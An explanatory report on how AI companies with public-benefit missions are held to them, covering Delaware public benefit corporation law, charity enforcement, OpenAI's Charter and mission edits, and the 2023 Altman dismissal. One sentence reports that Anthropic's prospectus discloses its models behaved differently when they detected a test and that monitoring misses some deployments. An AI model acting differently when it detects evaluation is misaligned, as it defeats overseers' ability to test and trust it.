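# How AI companies with public missions are held to them under public and political pressure

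## What a company mission binds and who can enforce it

Several of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have declared that their mission, or stated purpose, is to benefit humanity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described its primary fiduciary duty as a duty to humanity. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has committed to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses similar words. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the three statements and the legal forms behind them, which differ far more than the wording does. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and now runs its business through a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. Anthropic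 is also a PBC, with a trust that elects part of its board.

Lévesque concluded that all of them nonetheless resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. Only cases where the two conflicted can test this strong claim. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made the same point about Anthropic, telling the Associated Press that she expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

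Whether a company keeps its mission under pressure depends partly on the law, specifically on which document contains the promise and who has standing, the right to bring a claim to court. It also depends on people who control something the company needs, even though they may have no legal claim on the mission.

### Four kinds of promise

A published principle has the least legal force, and the company that wrote it can change it. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 document of principles, also began as a published statement. A company that misdescribes its conduct to investors may face a suit for misleading them, but that suit protects people who bought stock and does not enforce the principle.

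A purpose in a certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a Delaware corporation, has more force because it shapes what the directors must consider. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". The directors must consider both that purpose and the stockholders' financial interests.

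A charity's purpose binds it even more tightly, since a charity has no owners whose profits could compete with that purpose. In its original 2015 certificate, for example, OpenAI stated that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person" and described its property as "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose, as quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*.

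A contract, or an agreement with a regulator, has a named counterparty who can insist on performance. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with the attorney general of California, who had been reviewing its corporate reorganisation. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) refers in its recitals to OpenAI's representations that its nonprofit would keep control of the new for-profit company. An official with a signed agreement can point to a particular clause, whereas one enforcing only a charity's purpose must first persuade a judge of what benefiting humanity requires in the case at hand. The weakness of an agreement is that the two sides can usually change it between themselves.

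OpenAI carries all four kinds of promise at once, which is one reason why disputes about its mission have been hard to follow.

### Delaware's public benefit corporation

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to those they serve, who in an ordinary Delaware corporation are the stockholders. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, ruled in July 2026 that these directors must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). In 2013 Delaware created a different form, the public benefit corporation, with rules set out in a few short sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter.

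Section 362 defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation intended to produce a public benefit and "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner". A PBC's certificate must name at least one specific public benefit. The section defines public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Artistic, religious, medical and technological effects all qualify, and the section sets no minimum benefit.

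Section 365(a) contains the central duty. The board must manage the company in a way that balances three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the specific public benefit in the certificate.

The section does not rank the three or assign them weights. A board could comply whether it gave up revenue for safety or accepted more risk for growth, provided it had weighed all three.

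Section 365(b) protects the directors in two ways. First, they owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so a member of the public cannot sue Anthropic's directors under this law for neglecting humanity. Second, when a decision involves the balance, the law treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision was informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under Section 365(c), if there is no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purpose of the rules that let companies shield and indemnify their directors, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict.

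Section 366 requires the company to give stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board therefore both chooses the standards and reports on whether the company has met them. A company's certificate or bylaws may require it to publish the statement or have an outside party certify it, but section 366 requires neither.

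Section 367 lets stockholders sue to enforce the balance only if they own, individually or together, at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares are listed on a national securities exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% or $2 million in market value, so $2 million is enough at any company worth more than $100 million. Stockholders of a private AI company worth $500 billion would need about $10 billion of its stock to sue, but only $2 million after a listing.

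Stockholders who qualify to sue may still lose. *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026) describes the first ruling on the duties of PBC directors, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, issued on July 29, 2026. MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, was about to fall below the cash balance its lenders required. Two funds that already held 25.5% of its common stock offered new money in a deal that would let them convert about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in MPower's 2021 financing round. Full conversion would give the funds about 85% of the company. Holders of more than half the stock objected and demanded a vote, which the company's own lawyers and chief executive had also recommended. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a stockholder vote, and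 stockholders with roughly 30% of the company, fifteen times the threshold for a suit, sued.

The plaintiffs lost before the case reached the evidence. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that they had to allege facts suggesting that the directors had failed one of the three conditions in section 365(b). They had conceded that the committee was independent. They criticized how thoroughly it had searched for a better price, but their complaint did not address whether it had informed itself about students or the company's public benefit. The court read the sound judgment condition as a bar on waste, meaning a deal in which the company receives nothing at all for what it gives.

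The plaintiffs' grievance was financial, so the ruling does not settle how a court would treat a claim that directors had abandoned a mission. But section 365(b) protects any decision involving the balance among the three interests, whichever one loses out. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco say the decision gives informed and disinterested boards "significant protection and flexibility". Glover and Korn are more cautious. The plaintiffs had conceded a great deal and had not used their right to inspect the company's records before filing, the court left open whether it should examine a sale of control more strictly, and an appeal is possible.

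Some scholars doubted the form long before this ruling. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, collects their objections, including that people affected by the company have no right to sue and that courts defer heavily to directors when stockholders do. The form may also be close to redundant, because courts already decline to second-guess business decisions that directors of ordinary corporations make carefully and without a conflict of interest, including decisions that favour workers or the public. Michael Dorff, who teaches business law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Project Liberty, for *The new trend in tech*, that stockholders rarely win such suits unless directors acted in bad faith or had a conflict of interest.

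The redundancy argument is weakest when somebody wants to buy the company. Ordinary directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and *Drakes Landing* held that PBC directors have no such single aim. Gadinis illustrated the difference to Ortutay with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. A PBC board could have weighed the public's interest against the price, and section 365(b) would have protected its decision whether it refused or accepted the offer. PBC law therefore allows directors to keep a mission but does little to compel them to.

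Stockholders can also vote to convert a public benefit corporation (PBC) into an ordinary corporation. Delaware required a supermajority for this until 2020. There is little experience with large PBCs. The law firm Weil, in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, counts nearly two dozen that trade publicly or plan to. Ortutay's examples include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, both far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

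### Charities and purpose trusts

A charity's directors owe their duties to its purposes and have no stockholders to balance against the mission. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, said on a Lawfare podcast that a nonprofit, unlike a PBC, is required and not just permitted to put its charitable purpose above investors' interests, and that the attorney general can take it to court if it fails to do so.

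The attorney general oversees charities because their beneficiaries are usually the public at large, and no single member of the public has enough at stake to bear the cost of a lawsuit. A California Senate document traces this reasoning to *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a 1964 decision in which the state's highest court observed that usually nobody else is willing to sue or able to represent the public properly. Under the usual American rule, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, only a nonprofit's directors and the attorney general can enforce its directors' duties. Delaware does not extend that right to donors.

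California's list is somewhat longer. Under California's *Corporations Code section 5142*, the possible plaintiffs are:

- the corporation itself, or a member acting in its name;
- an officer or a director;
- a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the charity's assets;
- the attorney general, or a private person to whom the attorney general grants permission, known as a relator.

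Anyone else who sues must notify the attorney general, who may join the case. California's *Government Code section 12598* gives that office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, and lets it recover the costs of a case and suspend a charity's registration. The "public benefit corporations" mentioned in the section are a type of California nonprofit, unrelated to Delaware's PBC. Under California's *Government Code section 12591*, a court may not modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case, so a charity cannot loosen its purpose through a quiet agreement with a friendly plaintiff. These powers extend to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so they cover OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation.

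In theory, this is the strongest enforcement available for any of the four kinds of promise, but it depends on one office's attention and willingness to sue. In a brief to the state's Supreme Court, the California Attorney General (2022) said the office supervises well over 100,000 organisations. When a charity owns or controls a business, the attorney general can act on the business only through the charity. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* warned that if OpenAI's nonprofit gave up control of the operating company, the attorneys general might end up giving orders to a nonprofit that could not carry them out.

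Anthropic chose a different device, the purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, the person who creates it, called the settlor, gives property to trustees to manage for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a declared purpose and has no individual beneficiaries. Most American states now permit such trusts even when the purpose is not charitable. Because no beneficiary can sue, the settlor has to name someone to enforce the terms, and a court will appoint someone if the settlor does not.

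The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove part of the company's board. According to the lawyers who advised on the trust, the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds this curious because stockholders might well sue trustees who damage the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allow an unsafe but profitable strategy.

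### Who presses, and with what

Few of those who pressure an AI company over its mission go to court. Most have practical leverage, and several have no legal standing.

| Source of pressure | Lever | Legal power over the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Supplying or refusing capital; votes; the share price | A suit over the PBC balance, above the ownership threshold |
| Staff | Leaving, or threatening to; speaking out | None as employees |
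| Suppliers of computing power | Cutting off or rationing servers | Only what their contracts give them |
| Customers | Taking their business elsewhere | Only what their contracts give them |
| Press | Exposing what the company would rather keep quiet | None |
| Public opinion and campaigners | Damage to reputation; appeals to officials | None, unless an attorney general grants relator status |
| Government as regulator | Investigations, lawsuits, conditions for approval | Supervision of charities; enforcement of signed agreements |
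| Government as customer | Awarding or cancelling contracts | None beyond the contract |

Corporate law was built around pressure from investors, and the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had that pressure in mind when they coined "amoral drift" for a company's gradual loss of its social purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that at AI companies, staff and technology partners exert more pressure than investors do. OpenAI and Anthropic limited what ordinary stockholders could do, but paid staff and partners partly in equity, because a young company has little else to offer. Both groups want the share price to rise, as any investor does, and the company also cannot run without them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that its work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic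 Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days.

Customers can push a company toward its mission or away from it, depending on what they are buying. Gadinis points out that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which pay for trust and predictability. Musk's company xAI relies on advertising inside conversations, and a less constrained chatbot holds people's attention for longer. Competition can also change what customers will accept. Kreps wonders whether American companies will loosen their safeguards if Chinese models answer whatever a user asks.

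Press and public pressure depend on information, and companies that fail often hide that information. Gadinis cites five decades of corporate scandals, from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. A stock market listing should help, because public companies must file reports and answer investors' questions. Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment.

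Outside pressure can protect a company's mission as well as erode it. OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), credits the attorneys general of Delaware and California with getting the company to drop that plan. Campaigners had no power to block the restructuring, but the coalition Not For Private Gain has pledged in its *November Update* to monitor whether OpenAI keeps the resulting agreements, and both attorneys general have said publicly that they will hold it to them. Government pressure can also threaten a company's commitments. Anthropic has clashed with the federal government, a customer, to preserve its ban on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

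## OpenAI's Charter and how its wording has changed

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 to set out how it would pursue its mission until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company says it will try to build AGI itself, but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others do so.

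OpenAI has not always kept to the Charter's wording. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, first quoted the mission from the Charter and later restated it as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". Not For Private Gain (2026) objected to this habit, pointing out that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity whether or not OpenAI builds it. The difference matters because the Charter also commits OpenAI, in some circumstances, to stop competing with a rival and help it instead.

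### The Charter's principles

The Charter groups OpenAI's commitments under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. An outsider could tell much more easily that OpenAI had broken some of these commitments than others.

The Charter's section on benefits commits OpenAI to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the good of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Outsiders can point to harmful uses today, but they cannot test the commitment about AGI's deployment until AGI exists, and people will disagree about how much concentration of power is undue.

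The Charter's best-known sentence, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," appears under the same heading. The attorney general can hold the nonprofit's directors to their duties, and the Delaware Department of Justice says that office represents "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. Not For Private Gain warned during the restructuring that directors of the new PBC would have no such primary duty unless its certificate of incorporation gave them one. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the certificate requires them to consider only the mission, but this requirement applies only to safety and security issues.

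OpenAI also promises to "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" that could compromise broad benefit. This promise is easier to check because financial interests are documented. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, chief executive Sam Altman holds personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Those stakes do not prove a breach, because the promise is to act diligently, and judging that requires knowing how the board handled each conflict.

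Technical leadership is the easiest principle to check, because anyone can compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. OpenAI says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. Investors also have more reason to enforce this principle than any other. OpenAI quoted it in the 2025 letter, then argued that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing that structure. The Charter gave OpenAI a mission-based reason to do what investors wanted.

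In the Charter's section on cooperation, OpenAI commits to working with other research and policy institutions and to providing public goods. In 2018 these included publishing most of its AI research, but OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, so publishing less later would not break the commitment. OpenAI had been more open at the start. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It also told the tax authority that it did not plan "to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

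### The commitment to stop and assist

On long-term safety, the Charter commits OpenAI to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to adopt that research. It doesn't specify how much research OpenAI must do, so an outsider could show a breach only if the research more or less stopped.

The Charter's most unusual promise, also under this heading, is that OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but it suggests that a typical trigger would be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

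Critics care so much about the promise to stop competing because keeping it could put OpenAI out of business. Outsiders would easily see whether OpenAI had stopped, but they would struggle to show that it should have, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough, and is likely enough to succeed. The two-year figure is only an example, and experts could disagree about whether a given system meets the definition of AGI.

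These difficulties could soon matter in practice. Not For Private Gain cites a recent interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, some rivals are probably within two years of AGI too, and at least one of them, Anthropic, presents itself as safety-conscious. But OpenAI could also use the forecast to argue that its promise doesn't apply, because the promise covers only a project that gets close "before we do" and OpenAI expects to get there first. If OpenAI fell behind, it could still deny that the leader was value-aligned.

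In OpenAI's defence, nobody in 2018 could have written precise terms for joining efforts with an unknown project at an unknown date. Staff and officials can still cite a vague promise, but they cannot use its wording to show that the time to keep it has come.

### The mission statement from 2015 to 2024

The mission has changed more often than the Charter. In 2015 OpenAI's stated goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted AI to be widely shared, which its website now words as "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A copy posted on the day of the announcement, in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), instead ends the phrase with "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. Someone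 may only have been tidying an awkward phrase, but the page keeps its 2015 date, doesn't note the edit, and now contains no form of the word "safe".

The tax filings are a better record of how the wording has changed. As a charity, OpenAI's nonprofit must describe its mission every year on a public form, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether the nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison compared the descriptions in chronological order. The table follows his comparison and leaves out years without a change.

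| Tax year | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; "help the world build safe AI technology"; share plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the passage on openly sharing plans |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | The mission is now to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
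| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

Altman signed the 2024 form, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, on November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring. Its changed mission statement, which dropped "safely", did not draw wide attention until February 2026. The word had appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, although every earlier filing mentioned safe AI in some form. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) wrongly reported that "safely" had been in every previous filing.

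Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, had noticed the deletion. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* presents his view that it is a sign OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He also argued that if the mission does not mention safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it", because the restructuring tells directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

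The practical argument is the better of the two, but it rests on a tax form, and the nonprofit is bound by its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written while the restructuring was still a proposal, quoted the certificate as already giving the purpose in the short form, without "safely". The 2024 filing therefore brought the tax description into line with the certificate and the Charter. *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far in treating the edit as the removal of safety from the mission. Further down the same tax form, OpenAI still writes of AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the Delaware Department of Justice describes the nonprofit's mission as including the safe development of AGI. It is also hard to see how unsafe AGI could benefit everyone. Anthropic's purpose, as worded in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), does not contain "safely" either, and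 refers to developing AI "responsibly".

The other deletion Ebrahim noted, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", probably matters more. The phrase meant that the mission should come first when it conflicted with making money, and the new sentence has no equivalent. In 2017 Altman had explained the nonprofit form by saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", as quoted in the open letter. By late 2024 the old phrase no longer described OpenAI's position, because the company had accepted $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional business.

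In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had "rephrased" its mission in 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm to raise capital, and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Gioino presents this as the company's answer on the tax filing, but OpenAI published it almost eleven months before Altman signed the form. The explanation also fits the record poorly, because the short wording was already in the 2018 Charter and the tax filings used other wording until 2023. OpenAI also revised the wording in the filings three times after 2019, adding "safely" the third time.

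OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the restructuring in October 2025, described the company as dedicated to the "same mission" it had at its founding. Benefiting humanity has been the aim throughout, but the 2015 founding announcement did not mention AGI, and it promised freedom from financial pressure.

### The principles of April 2026

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five principles that guide its work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The statement repeats OpenAI's mission but does not mention the Charter. It uses the abbreviation AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter.

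Altman's five principles omit the Charter's fiduciary duty to humanity, its promise to minimize conflicts of interest, its expectation of publishing research, and its commitment to stop and assist. Altman instead offers users "very broad latitude" in using OpenAI's products, within limits meant to prevent harm. He also defends the company's spending, saying it buys huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue because it believes in universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the list as also a justification for business decisions, and probably a reply to criticism of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

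Several of OpenAI's promises about its own conduct have become statements about what everyone should do. The Charter commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. Altman says that OpenAI will resist such concentration, but he explains this as a need for democratic decisions about AI, "not just made by AI labs". On prosperity, he suggests that governments may need to consider new economic models. On safety, he writes that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and calls for society-wide defences against engineered pathogens. Much of this is sensible, and a company of OpenAI's size has reason to think about more than itself, but it cannot break a promise that depends on what governments do.

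Some criticism of the new text is unfair. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* says the text implies that OpenAI will put competitiveness ahead of AI for everyone. But the passage it quotes as support is about giving up some empowerment for more resilience, which is an argument for caution.

The end of the section on resilience comes closest to the old commitment. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the Charter in one respect, because it could apply while OpenAI is ahead. But Altman phrases it as an expectation, does not specify what would trigger it, and does not say that OpenAI would give way to anyone.

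Under the principle of adaptability, Altman reserves the right to revise the company's positions and promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". He does not explain whether the five principles replace the Charter or apply alongside it, which falls short of that promise. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) again named the five as the principles that "shape how we build AI".

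When Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the commitment to stop and assist intact. OpenAI must keep it there under its agreement with California, and Delaware's conditions also call for the new company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission. The Charter therefore remains in force alongside the principles of 2026, but the two differ on what OpenAI should do if a careful rival is close to AGI. The Charter says OpenAI should stop competing and help, while under the 2026 principles it may only need to collaborate for a time. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still accepts the older commitment, and to describe what it has done to prepare for it.

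## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. In its announcement, the board said its fundamental responsibility was to advance the company's mission and preserve the principles of its Charter. Four days later, it agreed to take Altman back. The board had full legal control of the company, so the episode directly tests how much a board can do with that control when staff, investors and a critical supplier all object.

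### The capped-profit structure

In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm consisting of several subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors. Staff moved into these subsidiaries and received equity too. The nonprofit's board still governed all of them. As Confino (2023) explained, the board answered to no shareholders, so even Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars, could not tell OpenAI what to do.

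Investors also accepted a cap on their returns. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would go to the nonprofit. A subsidiary's partnership agreement gave the charitable purpose priority over profit, and OpenAI's website advised investors to think of their investment as a kind of donation.

In practice, the profit cap gave the nonprofit less than it seemed to. In *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, Luciano-Adams (2026) reported the terms of Microsoft's 2023 investment, which witnesses described at the 2026 trial of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI. Microsoft could collect up to $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, about seven times its money, and this limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion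 in total before the nonprofit received the remaining profit. The nonprofit's share of that $275 billion was $6.08 billion, or about 2%.

The cap limited only the most extreme gains, so investors and staff still had a great deal to lose. The Sun Journal reported that OpenAI was valued at close to $90 billion shortly before the dismissal.

### Five days in November

The board had six members. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were co-founders. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

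Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. Removal became feasible only after several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The three independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting evidence, and he compiled a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, using a form of disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear".

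On Friday, November 17, the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Their stated reason, in OpenAI's announcement (2023), was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman decided to leave with Altman.

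By Saturday Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company that could employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. Toner publicly disputed this in a reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute. But she testified that a merger was "an option worth considering", according to Lopatto, who reported live from the trial. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

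On Sunday, negotiations over Altman's return stalled, partly because he and others wanted the directors to resign. The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, according to InvestmentNews' *Sam Altman to return as CEO at OpenAI*.

On Monday staff published a letter saying that unless the directors resigned, they might quit and join Microsoft, which had offered to hire all of them. Of about 770 employees, more than 500 had signed by the first counts, and the number later passed 750, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever, who also signed, wrote that day that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023).

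The other directors held out a little longer, prepared to find out whether staff would really leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), while venture capital investors looked for a way to use the courts to force them to reverse the decision. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new board that also included Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat. In a message to staff on November 29, published by Altman and Taylor, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board.

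### The remark about destroying the company

The staff letter, as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, alleged that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", but it did not explain how the remark came about. Sutskever testified under oath that, in a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly. She was rejecting an argument for reinstating Altman, and nothing in his account suggests that the directors wanted the company to collapse.

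Her answer is a defensible reading of the Charter, since the mission does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself or to survive. Even Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would fit the mission, although in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

But to let the company collapse, the directors would have needed to believe that humanity would be better off as a result. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made that hard to believe, because the staff would probably have resumed much the same work inside an ordinary for-profit corporation, with no Charter and no nonprofit above them. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. The directors may therefore have given in partly for the mission's sake, since a weakened nonprofit in charge of OpenAI was arguably better than none.

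The remark was still a serious mistake. Employees had heard no examples of what Altman had done wrong, and now they had reason to think the directors did not care whether the company survived.

### What the board could not control

The directors were in a strong legal position. Investors had no vote and normally no standing to enforce the directors' duties. One person at a venture fund told The Irish Times that a lawsuit might come the next day, without specifying what kind. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI's new board hired to review the events, later concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion.

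The company's value, however, depended on people who could leave and on computing power that Microsoft supplied. Staff also had money at stake. They had had few chances to sell their equity, and a sale of employee shares was pending when the board acted. During the crisis, investors were pulling out of such sales and considering valuing the equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. In February 2024, after Altman's return, the investment firm Thrive Capital bought employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

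This evidence doesn't show how many people signed for the money. Staff may also have liked Altman, feared for their work, or believed what they wrote about the mission. Sutskever, who held equity, testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing it. But because of the share sale, staff who were loyal to Altman also had a financial reason to support him, and hardly anyone had a financial reason to side with the board.

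Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable because they no longer had to choose between Altman and a job. Nadella estimated that hiring Altman, his leadership team and other staff could cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar, but Microsoft could afford it. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threats and gave Altman more leverage to demand his reinstatement. Nadella described the offer as a defensive move to keep the group from starting or joining a rival company. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

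Although Microsoft had no vote, it also influenced the choice of the new directors who would oversee OpenAI's mission. Altman and other insiders asked Nadella about candidates, and he objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. GeekWire reports that he also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that OpenAI could have ignored him, and Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically made the appointments.

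Nadella said he had proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

### A failed structure or a badly prepared decision

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the outcome to OpenAI's governance structure, which protected the mission from stockholders but not from staff and Microsoft. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" because they held equity and could also cripple the company by leaving. It argues that the nonprofit board was too remote from daily work to anticipate how they would react. The chapter describes its account of the board's thinking as speculative, and argues that a public benefit corporation would probably not have done any better.

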